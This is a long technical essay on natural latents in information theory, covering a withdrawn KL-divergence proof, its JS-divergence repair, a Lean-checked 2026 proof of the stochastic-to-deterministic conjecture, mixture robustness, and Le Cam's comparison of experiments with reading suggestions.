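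Gillen and Harwood illustrated this with an outcome that has probability zp under one distribution and zq under the other. If p is 0.5 and q is 0.005, the KL divergence is about 2.2 times its supposed approximation, however small z becomes. This ratio grows without limit as q shrinks.

An early reply to them on the post pointed out that every term of the expansion is multiplied by the probability itself, so the neglected third-order term does go to zero. But the second-order term goes to zero at the same rate, so the neglected part never becomes small relative to it. After a closer look, Wentworth and Lorell agreed with the criticism and said they were more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal for "a pretty big chunk" of their theory.

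That was too pessimistic about the September 2025 paper, whose main theorem doesn't use the withdrawn result and so still holds. But Wentworth and Lorell had rewritten the paper around deterministic latents because they believed this lost no generality, and for the next year nobody knew how often the theorem's conditions could be met when only a stochastic latent was available.

### Why KL errors do not chain

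Step 3 used Hellinger distance because KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Suppose coins A, B and C land heads with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.01.

D(A||B) = 0.21 bits

D(B||C) = 0.86 bits

D(A||C) = 2.33 bits

The two steps add up to 1.07 bits, less than half of the direct divergence. Taking square roots turns JS divergence into a metric, but KL divergence still violates the triangle inequality here, because the square roots of the two steps add up to 1.38 and the square root of the direct divergence is 1.53. For JS divergence, the corresponding square roots are 0.555 and 0.528, which satisfy the inequality.

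The log-ratios themselves add up perfectly well. What changes is the distribution that averages them:

D(A||C) = D(A||B) + E log(B/C), with the expectation under A

The last term is 2.12 bits. D(B||C) is only 0.86 bits because it averages the same log-ratio under B, where heads is half as likely as under A. C makes heads nearly impossible, and B gives heads too little weight for D(B||C) to show how badly C models A. If C lands heads with probability 2^(−1000) and B with probability 0.01, D(A||B) and D(B||C) add up to 12 bits, while D(A||C) is 499 bits.

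KL errors can be chained when every average is taken under the same distribution. While trying to repair the proof, Wentworth and Lorell showed that

D(P||R) ≤ D(P||Q) + D(P||S)

Their proof can be put in terms of a channel that discards X1 and draws it afresh given X2. This channel turns P into S and Q into R, so by the data processing inequality D(S||R) ≤ D(P||Q). S and R differ only in how Λ depends on X2, and P and S agree about X2 and Λ together. The average of log(S/R) is therefore the same under P as under S, and

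D(P||R) = D(P||S) + D(S||R)

In the two-coin example, D(P||R) is 0.86 millionths of a bit, within the limit of one millionth. But Γ's redundancy error is D(Q||R), which is an average under Q. The event that caused the problem, with X1 heads, X2 tails and the latent equal to 1, has probability zero under P, so no bound on an average under P can limit its contribution to D(Q||R).

### The proof with JS divergence

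On 31 October 2025, Lorell posted a proof that resampling does preserve natural latents if the errors are measured in JS divergence. The proof is a good test of how well you understand chapter 7 of Polyanskiy and Wu, because each step uses one general fact about f-divergences.

Let M = P[Λ]P[X1|Λ]P[X2|Λ], the factorization for mediation, and let M' be the same thing for Γ. The original errors are now

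ε1 = JS(P||Q), ε2 = JS(P||S), εmed = JS(P||M)

Write d(U,V) for the square root of JS(U||V).

One redundancy error is zero because Γ is drawn from a kernel that depends only on X1, which makes X2→X1→Γ a Markov chain by definition.

**JS(S||R) ≤ ε1** follows from the data processing inequality, applied to the same channel as before, which discards X1 and redraws it given X2. Lorell used joint convexity, which gives the same bound.

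**d(Q,S) ≤ √ε1 + √ε2.** This bound follows from applying the triangle inequality to the route from Q to S through P. It also requires symmetry, because ε1 was defined as the divergence of P from Q and the route runs from Q to P. KL divergence has neither property. Lorell applied the triangle inequality separately for each value of X and combined the results with Minkowski's inequality (the triangle inequality for root-mean-square averages), but the triangle inequality can also be applied directly to the joint distributions.

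**The other redundancy error.** A second use of the triangle inequality gives

d(Q,R) ≤ d(Q,S) + d(S,R) ≤ 2√ε1 + √ε2

so Γ's remaining redundancy error is at most (2√ε1+√ε2)².

**The mediation error.** Consider a channel that discards X1 and draws it afresh given the latent. It turns P into M. It also turns Q into M', because X1 and the latent have the same joint distribution under P and Q. By data processing, JS(M||M') ≤ ε1. The triangle inequality, with stops at P and M, then gives

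d(Q,M') ≤ d(Q,P) + d(P,M) + d(M,M') ≤ 2√ε1 + √εmed

and the mediation error is at most (2√ε1+√εmed)².

If all three original errors equal ε, both bounds are 9ε. The failed proof has the same factor because its argument is nearly the same. Its third step, by itself, proves the redundancy half of the claim for squared Hellinger distance.

In the two-coin example, Λ's JS redundancy errors are 0.16 millionths of a bit and Γ's is 0.44 millionths. The ratio stays at 2.8 as the copying error rate goes to zero.

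### Why this gives no bound in KL

JS divergence is at most 0.35 times KL divergence, so if a natural latent has KL errors of at most ε, its resampled version has JS errors of at most about 3.1ε. JS divergence gives no general bound on KL divergence, for the same reason that total variation gives none. In the two-coin example, Γ's JS error stays at 2.8 times the original, while its KL error grows without limit relative to the original.

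Lorell left open whether the theory could switch to JS. A JS mediation error is not a conditional mutual information. It can never exceed one bit, even when X1 and X2 are copies of the same million random bits and a constant latent leaves a million bits of dependence between them. The main translation theorem also relies on the chain rule for KL divergence, so it would need a new proof and probably a different conclusion. Lorell's result repairs only the first stage of the August argument, and the second stage uses mutual informations throughout.

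### The conjecture after the failed proof

A false lemma doesn't make the theorem false. Resampling is one way to build a deterministic latent, and a better way might exist.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Gillen and Harwood (2026) looked for distributions on which every deterministic latent does badly. They compared the sum of the three errors for the best stochastic latent with the same sum for the best deterministic one. For two fair coins, the deterministic total was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic total. The worst case comes when the coins disagree 11% of the time. The coins then share half a bit of information, and each leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the other, so a constant latent and an exact copy of the first coin have the same total error. They found nothing worse when they searched over observables with three values each.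 For fair coins they came close to a proof, but they showed only that their stochastic latent was a local optimum.

They also suggested a strategy for the general case. The constant latent, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2 are always available, and their errors are I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). The conjecture would follow if every stochastic latent had an error of at least some fixed fraction of the smallest of these. A reader showed that this strategy can't work in general. If two strings of 2k random bits have identical first halves and independent second halves, the shared half is an exact natural latent, with zero error, but all three quantities equal k bits.

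### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026 Lorell announced a proof, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. The errors are the original ones based on KL divergence. For any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × ( I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(X2;Λ|X1) + I(X1;Λ|X2) )

for every latent Λ, where C is a universal constant. Lorell's proof gives C = 1771.

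Lorell spent about a month getting language models to write the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step. He published no prose version and admitted that he had not gone through the internals very carefully. The checker makes a wrong step unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the formal statement matches the intended one, a concern that one reader raised. Another reader had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture before the announcement, without AI. With a little extra code to connect the two, Lorell's proof also proved that version, and it passed a stricter checker designed to catch cheating. This is much better evidence than the August 2025 proof had when it appeared.

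The main mathematical objection concerned the theorem's use of summed errors. A contributor wanted a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent has no more mediation error than the stochastic one and at most a constant times its redundancy error. A reader replied with a counterexample written by the language model Claude Opus 5, and the contributor accepted it. Let X2 be a copy of a fair coin X1 that is wrong 10% of the time, and let Λ reveal X1 with probability 1% and otherwise be blank. Λ has a mediation error of 0.526 bits, and its redundancy errors add up to 0.0047 bits. A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.531 bits, slightly more than the stronger theorem allows. Any other deterministic latent has redundancy errors of at least 0.469 bits, about a hundred times those of Λ, and this ratio grows without limit as Λ reveals X1 more rarely. The original theorem still holds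 easily here, because the constant latent's extra 0.005 bits of mediation error hardly matter in the sum.

The constant quickly fell to 698 and then to 96 after the announcement. Another Lean proof showed that it can't be lower than 1.948, so the numerical searches that had suggested about 1.82 or 1.84 had missed the worst cases. A contributor extended the result to any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

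Even a factor of 96 is too large for most uses. A constant latent always has a total error of I(X1;X2), so the theorem is informative only if the stochastic errors total less than about 1% of I(X1;X2). The gas has stochastic errors totaling one bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits, but the constant latent already achieves 16. Lorell expects the true factor to be between 2 and 5, and proving a factor in that range would give a useful bound for the gas.

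### Mixing in one percent of another world

The second case concerns error in the agents' predictions rather than in the latent. Wentworth and Lorell's translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about the observables. Real agents would agree only roughly, so researchers would like a version that requires only a small KL divergence between their predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gave a counterexample to any such version.

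It depends on how little KL divergence charges for a mixture. Let A and C be any two distributions, and let B = 0.99A + 0.01C. B gives every outcome at least 0.99 times the probability that A gives it, so the ratio A/B is never more than 1/0.99, and

D(A||B) ≤ log(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits

The bound holds whatever C is, and C may describe a completely different world.

Suppose X1 and X2 are strings of a million bits. Under Alice's distribution, A, they are independent and random. Under C, X1 is random and X2 is an exact copy of it. Bob's distribution is the mixture B.

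For Alice, a constant is an exact natural latent, because the two strings are independent. For Bob, the same constant has a mediation error of about 10,000 bits, because there is a 1% chance that the strings share a million bits. A much better latent for Bob is the string itself if X1 and X2 match, and a blank if they don't. It mediates almost perfectly, and someone who knows either string is uncertain only about whether the other matches, which amounts to 0.081 bits. This latent is therefore a deterministic natural latent with an error of 0.081 bits, and it contains about 10,000 bits of information that Alice's lacks.

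Here the two agents are close in only one direction, since D(B||A) is about 10,000 bits. In the post's example, they are close in both. Alice gives the copying world a probability of 2^(−50) and Bob gives the independent world the same probability, so each needs about 50 bits of evidence to adopt the other's view. A constant is natural for Alice, and X1 is natural for Bob, each to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet Bob's latent contains a million bits and Alice's contains none, a difference far larger than 50 bits. This difference can grow exponentially with the divergence between the agents.

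### Possible remedies

The post suggests that KL divergence may be the wrong measure of agreement. Using total variation distance instead would exclude the post's own example. The two agents there have a total variation distance of almost 1, the maximum, so a theorem that required a small distance would not apply to them.

It doesn't deal with the 1% mixture, where total variation is at most 0.01 and JS divergence is 0.005 bits. The problem there is the size of the variables. An event with probability 1% can carry a million bits, and so can change an entropy by 10,000 bits. Fano's inequality allows for the same effect. If Alice always guesses that Bob's latent is blank, she is right 99% of the time, but its entropy given what she knows can still be 10,000 bits.

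Another remedy is to require the latent to be natural under each distribution in the mixture. Bob's latent in the 1% example, the matching string or a blank, is natural under all three distributions. It is almost always blank under A and always equal to X1 under C. An agent who used it would not have to change latents after learning which world was real. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives a theorem about latents that meet this requirement. Its motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing.

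The tiny-mixtures post redraws each observable given the others and uses the redrawn values as the latent, whereas the August 2025 proof redrew the latent itself. In the 50-bit example, Alice's and Bob's latents of this kind still differ by about a million bits of information. But the agents nearly agree on what each value means, because their predictions of X given that value differ by only about 100 bits on average. A July 2024 addition to the post proves a general bound of this sort, which gets worse in proportion to the number of variables. The post calls the bound mediocre and suggests working with a few variables at a time.

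A third option is to assume that the environment has one true distribution and require each agent's latent to be approximately natural under it. This removes the problem by assumption, but neither agent can check whether its latent meets the requirement, because neither can observe the true distribution.

If Bob mixes any amount of the independent world into the copying world, every pair of strings becomes possible, which rules out an exact natural latent, as it did for the gas. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) notes more generally that a typical distribution has no exact natural latent. Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), notes that one percent of noise is enough to destroy one.

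### Is robustness even desirable?

Several readers of the tiny-mixtures post doubted that it had found a defect. One imagined two rival theories of the brain and a short paper reporting an experiment that decides between them. The paper conveys few bits, but after reading it neuroscientists may divide the brain into quite different parts. On this view, concepts *should* sometimes change after a small update. This reader also argued that the number of bits means little here, because the same conclusion might come from a mass of raw data or from an abstract and the authors' reputations. Another reader compared the example to a phase change and would be content if such transitions were rare.

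A third was more worried, because natural latents were supposed to identify which concept a person means, and here two agents with closely matching predictions have different latents. The reply was that Alice and Bob believe they live in very different worlds, and that people and language models probably don't differ in this way. That may be true, but nobody in the discussion offered a measurement. A small KL divergence between a person's predictions and a model's could not settle the matter, since it could occur whether or not they differ in this way.

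The most practical reply was that a sensible agent would keep a separate latent and a probability for each hypothesis, as people do with two incompatible theories, rather than derive one latent from the whole mixture. In the million-bit example, this gives roughly the matching string or a blank. A translation theorem for such agents would therefore have to compare their hypotheses as well as their overall predictions.

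In the discussion of their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell confirmed that the theorems are not always robust when agreement about the observables is only approximate. They said that the Solomonoff version, which uses program lengths instead of a shared probability distribution, is robust in that case.

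## Le Cam and the comparison of statistical experiments

The theory of comparison of experiments is the study of when one source of data is as good as another for every decision that depends on the same unknown. When it isn't as good, the theory provides a measure of how much the substitution can increase the loss. Natural latents raise a similar question, because Bob's latent has to stand in for Alice's. The main theorem's answer is in bits, averaged over everything that might happen, while Lucien Le Cam's is a worst-case limit on the extra loss.

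*Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) introduces the subject with an example from a textbook by Le Cam and Grace Yang. A physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14 can count how many atoms in a sample decay in two hours or measure how long the first million decays take. Each method is a *statistical experiment*, or channel, which is a family of distributions of the data, one for each possible value of an unknown parameter θ. Here θ is the half-life, and the data are a whole number in the first experiment and a length of time in the second.

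### Blackwell's theorem

Let experiment E have distributions Pθ, and let F have distributions Qθ. E is *more informative* than F if some Markov kernel K satisfies

K Pθ = Qθ for every θ

where K Pθ is the distribution we get by drawing data from Pθ and passing them through K. Someone with data from E can then produce data from F by adding noise. K has to be the same for every θ, because the person adding the noise doesn't know θ. The definition allows ties, so a sufficient statistic and the full data are each more informative than the other.

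A decision problem consists of a set of actions and a loss for each action at each θ. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that E is more informative than F if and only if, in every decision problem and under every prior, the best rule based on E has an average loss no higher than that of the best rule based on F.

If F is E with noise added, then E is at least as good in every decision problem, because someone with E's data can add the noise and then do whatever someone with F's data would do. The converse is more surprising, since it says that if E is at least as good in each decision problem separately, then a single kernel turns E into F.

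Mutual information comes from one of these decision problems. Suppose the action is to assign a probability to each value of θ, and the loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to the true value. Van Rooyen (2025) shows in *On Experiments* that the data then reduce the lowest possible average loss by their mutual information with θ. An experiment that is more informative in Blackwell's sense therefore carries at least as many bits about θ, which is the data processing inequality again. But an experiment can carry more bits than another without being more informative in that sense.

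For example, let θ be a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A good sensor misreads θ with probability 0.1. A poor sensor misreads it with probability 0.2, but we can take three readings from the poor sensor, with independent errors. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess about θ and 0 for a right guess.

| | One good reading | Three poor readings |
|---|---|---|
| Information about θ | 0.531 bits | 0.594 bits |
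| Average loss if one must guess | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| Average loss if one may also pass, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.056 |

The good reading is wrong 10% of the time and the majority of the three poor readings is wrong 10.4% of the time, so the good reading is slightly better when one has to guess. The poor readings are much better when one may pass. All three agree 52% of the time and are then wrong only 1.5% of the time, so it is better to guess when they agree and pass when they don't. The option to pass doesn't help with the good reading, because its chance of error is always 10%. Since each experiment is better for one of these two problems, neither is more informative than the other.

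### Deficiency and Le Cam distance

Le Cam's deficiency, which he published in 1964, applies to every pair of experiments with the same parameter, including pairs that Blackwell's ordering cannot rank:

δ(E,F) = inf over K of sup over θ of TV(K Pθ, Qθ)

It judges each kernel by the value of θ where its imitation of F is worst, and then takes the best kernel. (The infimum, inf, is the smallest value or the limit of smaller and smaller ones, and the supremum, sup, is the same for the largest.) The Le Cam distance is the larger of the two deficiencies:

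Δ(E,F) = max{ δ(E,F), δ(F,E) }

If E has deficiency δ relative to F, then for any decision problem with losses between 0 and 1 and any rule based on F, there is a rule based on E whose expected loss is at most δ higher at every θ. We get this rule by passing E's data through the best kernel and then applying F's rule. By data processing, the resulting distribution of actions is within δ of the original in total variation, so the expected losses differ by at most δ. If no kernel attains the infimum, the same argument works for any amount above δ. For example, if losses range from $0 to $1,000, a deficiency of 0.05 means that using E costs at most $50 more on average, whatever θ is.

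*The randomization theorem* is the converse. Suppose that for every rule based on F, and every loss between 0 and 1, some rule based on E comes within ε at every θ. Then δ(E,F) is at most ε. van Rooyen proves a version in which the errors are averaged over a prior, and the same idea works for the worst case:

1. Fix a rule based on F. For each loss, E has a matching rule, which may depend on the loss.
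2. A minimax theorem, like the one for two-player games, reverses the order and gives one rule that works for all losses at once.
3. Two rules whose expected losses differ by at most ε for every loss must produce distributions of actions within ε of each other in total variation.
4. Now choose the problem in which the action is to name an outcome of F, and let F's rule be to name the outcome it observed. E's matching rule is then a kernel that imitates F to within ε.

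With ε = 0 this gives the harder half of Blackwell's theorem.

*On statistical Calderón problems* (2019) describes the deficiency δ(E,F) as the worst-case error in reconstructing a decision rule for experiment F from the data of experiment E. The minimax risk with E is therefore at most δ(E,F) higher than with F.

### Two noisy channels

Let E be a channel that flips a bit with probability 0.1, and let F be one that flips it with probability 0.2. E can imitate F exactly by flipping its output again with probability 0.125, because the final output is then wrong with probability

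0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 0.875 = 0.2

so δ(E,F) = 0.

In the other direction, someone with F's output could leave it unchanged. For either input, the chance of error is then 20% instead of 10%, which is a total variation distance of 0.1, so δ(F,E) is at most 0.1.

To prove that no kernel does better, write P0 and P1 for E's output distributions when the input is 0 and 1, and Q0 and Q1 for F's. Suppose K brings Q0 within d of P0 and Q1 within d of P1. By the triangle inequality,

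TV(P0,P1) ≤ TV(P0,KQ0) + TV(KQ0,KQ1) + TV(KQ1,P1)

The left side is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The first and last terms on the right are at most d. By the data processing inequality, the middle term is at most TV(Q0,Q1), which is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. So 0.8 ≤ 2d + 0.6, and d is at least 0.1. The deficiency δ(F,E) and the Le Cam distance are therefore both exactly 0.1.

The same argument shows that three poor readings have a deficiency of only 0.004 relative to one good reading, and taking the majority achieves it. The deficiency of one good reading relative to three poor ones is 0.044. It can't be lower, because when passing is allowed, the average loss is 0.100 with the good reading and 0.056 with the three poor ones. A kernel that achieves 0.044 replaces the good reading with three copies of itself with probability 0.52, two copies and one opposite reading with probability 0.42, and one copy and two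 opposite readings with probability 0.06. Its output has the right probability of exactly one error and of exactly two, but all three readings are wrong 5.2% of the time instead of 0.8%.

Factors of 2 need some care here because the sources scale total variation differently. Delatte (2022), in *Le Cam's comparison of experiments*, notes that van der Vaart (2002), in *The statistical work of Lucien Le Cam*, uses a total variation twice as large, which doubles the deficiency. Van Rooyen uses two scales in the same paper. In his example with two unknowns, total variation is half the largest difference in probability, but the convex function he gives for total variation makes it twice that difference.

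The bound also depends on the range of the losses. Mariucci's main statement of the risk theorem allows losses from −1 to 1 but keeps the bound at δ. If a right guess has a loss of −1 and a wrong one a loss of 1, the two channels have risks of −0.8 and −0.6, and the gap of 0.2 exceeds the deficiency of 0.1. The version in Mariucci's introduction, with losses from 0 to 1, is correct.

### Finding and combining deficiencies

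Deficiencies obey a triangle inequality:

δ(E,G) ≤ δ(E,F) + δ(F,G)

The proof applies the two kernels one after the other. By data processing, the second kernel doesn't enlarge the first one's error, and total variation is a metric, so the errors add. The withdrawn proof about resampling required KL errors to combine in this way, which they don't do.

If the parameter and the data have finitely many values, a computer can find the best kernel by solving a linear program. Otherwise, exact values of the Le Cam distance are rare, according to Mariucci, and most known examples are by Erik Torgersen. Upper bounds are easier to find. If two experiments have the same possible outcomes, the kernel can leave the data unchanged, so the Le Cam distance is at most the largest total variation distance between Pθ and Qθ. *The Le Cam distance between density estimation, Poisson processes and Gaussian white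 noise* (2016) extends this into a chain of bounds, in which total variation is at most the Hellinger distance, which is at most the square root of the KL divergence.

Hellinger distance is useful for repeated readings because the squared distance between two sets of independent readings is at most the sum of the squared distances for each reading. Suppose one sensor misreads a bit with probability 0.100 and another with probability 0.101, and we read each 100 times. Adding up the total variation distances gives a bound of 0.1 on the Le Cam distance between the two sets of readings. Adding up the squared Hellinger distances and taking the square root gives a tighter bound of 0.017.

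### Latents as data about the observables

In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can guarantee that her latent ΛA is a stochastic function of Bob's latent ΛB. To compare this with Blackwell's ordering, we can treat the observables X as the unknown parameter and each latent as data about them. Alice's experiment is then the kernel P[ΛA|X] and Bob's is P[ΛB|X]. Bob's experiment is more informative than Alice's if he can add noise to his latent and get a variable with the same distribution given X as hers.

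The draft's condition is stronger, because it requires ΛA to be independent of X given ΛB. For the two channels, let X be a fair bit, let ΛB be a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, and let ΛA be another copy, with independent errors, that is wrong 20% of the time. Bob's experiment is more informative than Alice's, but learning the value of her latent would give him another 0.105 bits about X, so the draft's condition fails. He can add noise to his own latent to get a variable with the same error rate as hers, but this gives him no new information about X.

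Blackwell's ordering depends only on the two kernels, while the draft's condition also depends on how the two latents are related. The draft assumes that they are independent given X, which Alice can always arrange by redrawing her latent from P[ΛA|X] with new randomness. This assumption doesn't make the two conditions equivalent, because the two noisy copies satisfy it.

The two conditions become equivalent when Alice wants a guarantee that covers every latent Bob might use. As in the deterministic case, Bob could use either X1 or X2 as his latent. His experiment is then more informative than hers only if the distribution of her latent given both observables depends on just the one he uses. Requiring this for both X1 and X2 gives the two exact stochastic redundancy conditions. The draft's theorem then gives its stronger condition too, for every latent that mediates. Alice's latent therefore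 has to be natural under either condition.

Wentworth and Lorell describe a natural latent as minimal among mediating latents and maximal among redundant ones. By Blackwell's theorem, this means that if an exact natural latent exists, then in any decision whose loss depends on the observables, someone who knows any mediating latent can do at least as well as someone who knows the natural latent.

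### A translation theorem in total variation

Approximate versions require choosing an error measure. For deterministic latents, the main theorem already limits Bob's extra loss. He guesses Alice's latent and acts as she would. His guess is wrong with probability at most εmed/2 + εred, and a wrong guess adds at most 1 to his loss, so his average loss exceeds hers by at most that probability.

For stochastic latents, deficiency suggests a different theorem, with a short proof. Write A(X) for the distribution of Alice's latent given X. Suppose a kernel K1 that uses only X1 imitates A(X) to within a, in total variation averaged over X, and a kernel K2 that uses only X2 does the same. Suppose also that Bob's latent mediates exactly. By the triangle inequality,

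E TV(K1(X1), K2(X2)) ≤ 2a

Let L(ΛB) be the average of K2(X2) given Bob's latent. Once ΛB is known, X1 says nothing more about X2, so we can average over X2 while holding X1 fixed. Total variation is convex, so averaging K2(X2) cannot increase the expected distance:

E TV(K1(X1), L(ΛB)) ≤ 2a

One more use of the triangle inequality gives

E TV(A(X), L(ΛB)) ≤ 3a

So Bob can draw a substitute for Alice's latent from L(ΛB). If losses depend on X and lie between 0 and 1, his average loss is at most 3a higher than it would be with her latent.

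Approximate mediation adds only one term to the bound. If the joint distribution of X1, X2 and ΛB is within m of its factorization in total variation, the bound becomes 3a + m. Approximate agreement between the agents adds another. If a is the error under Alice's predictions, and her predictions about X are within t of Bob's in total variation, then each redundancy error under Bob's predictions is at most a + t. The bound on his extra loss, averaged under his own predictions, is

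3a + m + 3t

This theorem handles the mixture that contained 1% of another world. In that example, Bob's latent was blank 99% of the time but held about 10,000 bits that Alice's constant lacked. Someone who always treats Bob's latent as blank loses at most 0.01 on average in any decision problem with losses between 0 and 1. The two latents are therefore nearly interchangeable for decisions with bounded losses, even though they are far apart in bits.

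The theorem is weaker when we start from errors in bits. Pinsker's inequality turns a redundancy error of 0.01 bits into a total variation of up to 0.059, which makes 3a about 0.18. For the unrounded temperature of the gas, with its error of half a bit, the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. The bound is better for the rounded temperature, because one chunk gives the wrong value at most 3% of the time. Bob's extra loss is then at most 0.09 if his latent mediates almost exactly.

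A small deficiency also doesn't bound the number of bits lost. An experiment that reveals a random million-bit string 99% of the time, and nothing otherwise, has a deficiency of only 0.01 relative to one that always reveals it, but carries 10,000 fewer bits on average. Le Cam's guarantee doesn't cover this difference because it applies to bounded losses, and logarithmic loss is unbounded. Anyone who needs to know how much of Alice's latent Bob can recover, and not just how well he can act without it, still needs the theorem with entropies.

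### Average and worst case

The theorem just proved averages over X, whereas Le Cam's deficiency takes the worst value of the parameter. van Rooyen's averaged deficiency is

min over K of E TV(K Pθ, Qθ)

with θ drawn from a prior. If every θ has positive probability, this is zero exactly when the ordinary deficiency is zero. For approximate imitation the two can be very different.

The earlier coin has bias 0.9 with probability 0.999 and bias 0.8 otherwise. Suppose we replace a thousand flips with their median, which is nearly always heads. The median's averaged deficiency is about 0.001, because we can generate flips with bias 0.9 and almost always have the right bias. Its ordinary deficiency is about one half, because no single way of generating flips works well for both biases. If the two biases are equally likely, the averaged deficiency is also about one half. For finite experiments,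 Le Cam's deficiency is the averaged deficiency under the worst prior.

The two-coin counterexample to the resampling claim shows the same gap for a latent. In it, Λ is 1 half the time when both coins land heads, and always 0 otherwise. The coins almost always match, so the averaged deficiency for imitating Λ from X1 is only 0.25 millionths. But someone who sees only that X1 landed heads must use the same distribution for Λ whether or not X2 landed heads. The best compromise makes Λ equal to 1 a quarter of the time, which is wrong by 0.25 in both cases, so this latent is far from redundant by Le Cam's standard.

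That standard is too strict for most natural latents if X is the parameter. In the gas, one chunk could in principle be much hotter than the other, and someone who sees only the first chunk cannot allow for every such possibility. The worst-case deficiency for the temperature is close to 1, even though such large differences almost never happen.

It makes more sense to use the temperature as the parameter and the chunks as data. Stochastic redundancy then means that one chunk can stand in for both. Each chunk gives an estimate of the temperature with a nearly normal error, and the two together give one with half the variance. The deficiency of one chunk relative to both is therefore about 0.17, the total variation distance between two normal distributions with the same mean, one with twice the variance of the other. So in any decision with losses between 0 and 1, having only one chunk raises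 the expected loss by at most about 0.17 at any temperature. Like the half-bit redundancy error, this figure doesn't shrink when both chunks get bigger.

### A related measure of redundancy

No work on natural latents seems to cite Le Cam. The March 2025 draft cites neither him nor Blackwell. Its five references are to Quine, Judea Pearl's book on causality and three works about neural networks.

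Blackwell's ordering does appear in partial information decomposition, a neighbouring field that studies how several sources share information about a target. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Partial information decomposition*, measures redundancy by the most information about the target that a variable can carry while being no more informative, in Blackwell's sense, than any single source. Redundancy in natural latents is different. If two sensors each misread a hidden coin 10% of the time, with independent errors, they are equally informative about it, so all 0.531 bits each carries count as redundant. When the coin is tested as a natural latent, it still has a redundancy error of 0.211 bits, because the second sensor adds that much information about the coin to what the first provides.

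Kolchinsky's measure can be defined even for sources that have no joint distribution, such as recordings of the same brain region in younger and older people. Natural latents need a joint distribution because mediation concerns how the observables depend on one another.

Kolchinsky also relaxes the exact ordering in a way that may interest natural-latent researchers. In the relaxed version, a summary computed from a randomly chosen source may contain, given the target, a limited amount of information about which source it came from. With two equally likely sources, this amount is the JS divergence between the summary's two possible distributions, averaged over the target. It plays the same role as an averaged deficiency but is measured in bits. Unlike the exact measure, the resulting trade-off curve varies continuously with the probabilities.

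### What to read

Le Cam's *Asymptotic Methods in Statistical Decision Theory* (1986) is a poor place to start. Markov kernels are not general enough for the full theory, so Le Cam replaced them with more abstract maps and, as Delatte notes, eventually did without sample spaces. Le Cam warned that statistics students may not have met vector lattices and summarized the relevant facts in an appendix. According to the University of California Academic Senate's obituary, *Lucien Le Cam*, the abstract style of the book and much of his other work delayed the influence of his ideas.

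The parts that matter here have much easier introductions. Tamuz's *The Value and Cost of Information* starts with an unknown that has only two values and includes exercises. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, a lecture in an online Python course, includes a Bayesian reading of the theorem. Van Rooyen avoids measure theory by working with finite sets throughout, and gives short proofs of both Blackwell's theorem and the randomization theorem. The sections on the geometry of loss functions can wait.

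Section 2 of Mariucci's survey is a good next step. It gives the general definitions, but only for experiments where Markov kernels are enough. One displayed formula for deficiency in terms of risk has its operations in the wrong order, so it would require a single rule based on E to match every rule based on F at once. Delatte's notes have the right order and give page references to the larger books. According to Mariucci, the original risk theorem is on page 20 of Le Cam's book.

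Le Cam and Yang's *Asymptotics in Statistics: Some Basic Concepts* (1990, second edition 2000) is recommended in the obituary as an introduction to the same material, an "elementary version" of the big book. It is elementary only by comparison, but its second chapter, on experiments, deficiencies and distances, is the one to try first. Torgersen's *Comparison of Statistical Experiments* (1991) is better for looking up particular results than for reading through. Its Chapter 6 has the general risk theorem and the bounds by total variation.

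Most of Le Cam's theory is about large samples. The slides *Le Cam's Asymptotic Theory in a Nutshell* cover six topics, and only one, convergence of experiments, is mainly about comparing experiments. Another, local asymptotic normality, explains why a large sample is often nearly equivalent to a single normal observation whose mean is the unknown parameter. This is the idea behind treating a gas chunk as a normal estimate of the temperature. Aad van der Vaart's textbook *Asymptotic Statistics* (1998) covers local asymptotic normality in chapter 7 and limits of experiments in chapter 9, and is a better source for both than Le Cam's own book.

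Raginsky's *Shannon meets Blackwell and Le Cam* (2011) connects the comparison of experiments with channels and codes, so it suits a reader who has studied Polyanskiy and Wu. Information theorists call a channel *degraded* relative to another when it is a noisier version of the other in Blackwell's sense. Shannon's ordering of channels is broader because it also allows the input to be randomized, in coordination with the randomization of the output.

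Someone who wants to follow or check the existing natural-latent proofs can skip Le Cam, because none of them uses deficiency. The definitions and the randomization theorem are worth a few days if the goal is to prove new translation theorems, especially ones for agents whose predictions only roughly agree. The 1986 book is for the rare reader who needs a more general result than Torgersen or van der Vaart provides.

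## Gaps the three books leave

The recommended chapters of the three books don't cover Bayes nets, information diagrams, common information, rounding or constrained optimization, and a reader can get stuck on natural-latent work without them. Each takes at most a chapter or two to learn.

### Bayes nets as claims about a distribution

In natural-latent proofs, only the missing arrows in a Bayes net matter, but people who learned Bayes nets as a way to build models tend to read an arrow as a cause, or at least as a dependence. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*, describe a Bayes net as a set of conditional independence statements. A distribution has to satisfy all of them, but it may satisfy others too. For example, if A and B are two fair coins and C records whether they match, the net A→C←B holds exactly, and A and C are independent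 despite the arrow between them.

The d-separation rule gives the independences that a graph guarantees, and these hold approximately when the graph holds approximately. If a graph has a diagram error of at most ε, and Z d-separates X and Y, then I(X;Y|Z) ≤ ε. To prove this, let Q be P's factorization over the graph, so that D(P||Q) ≤ ε. Dropping the variables other than X, Y and Z cannot increase this divergence. Under Q, X and Y are independent given Z, so factorization transfer gives the bound.

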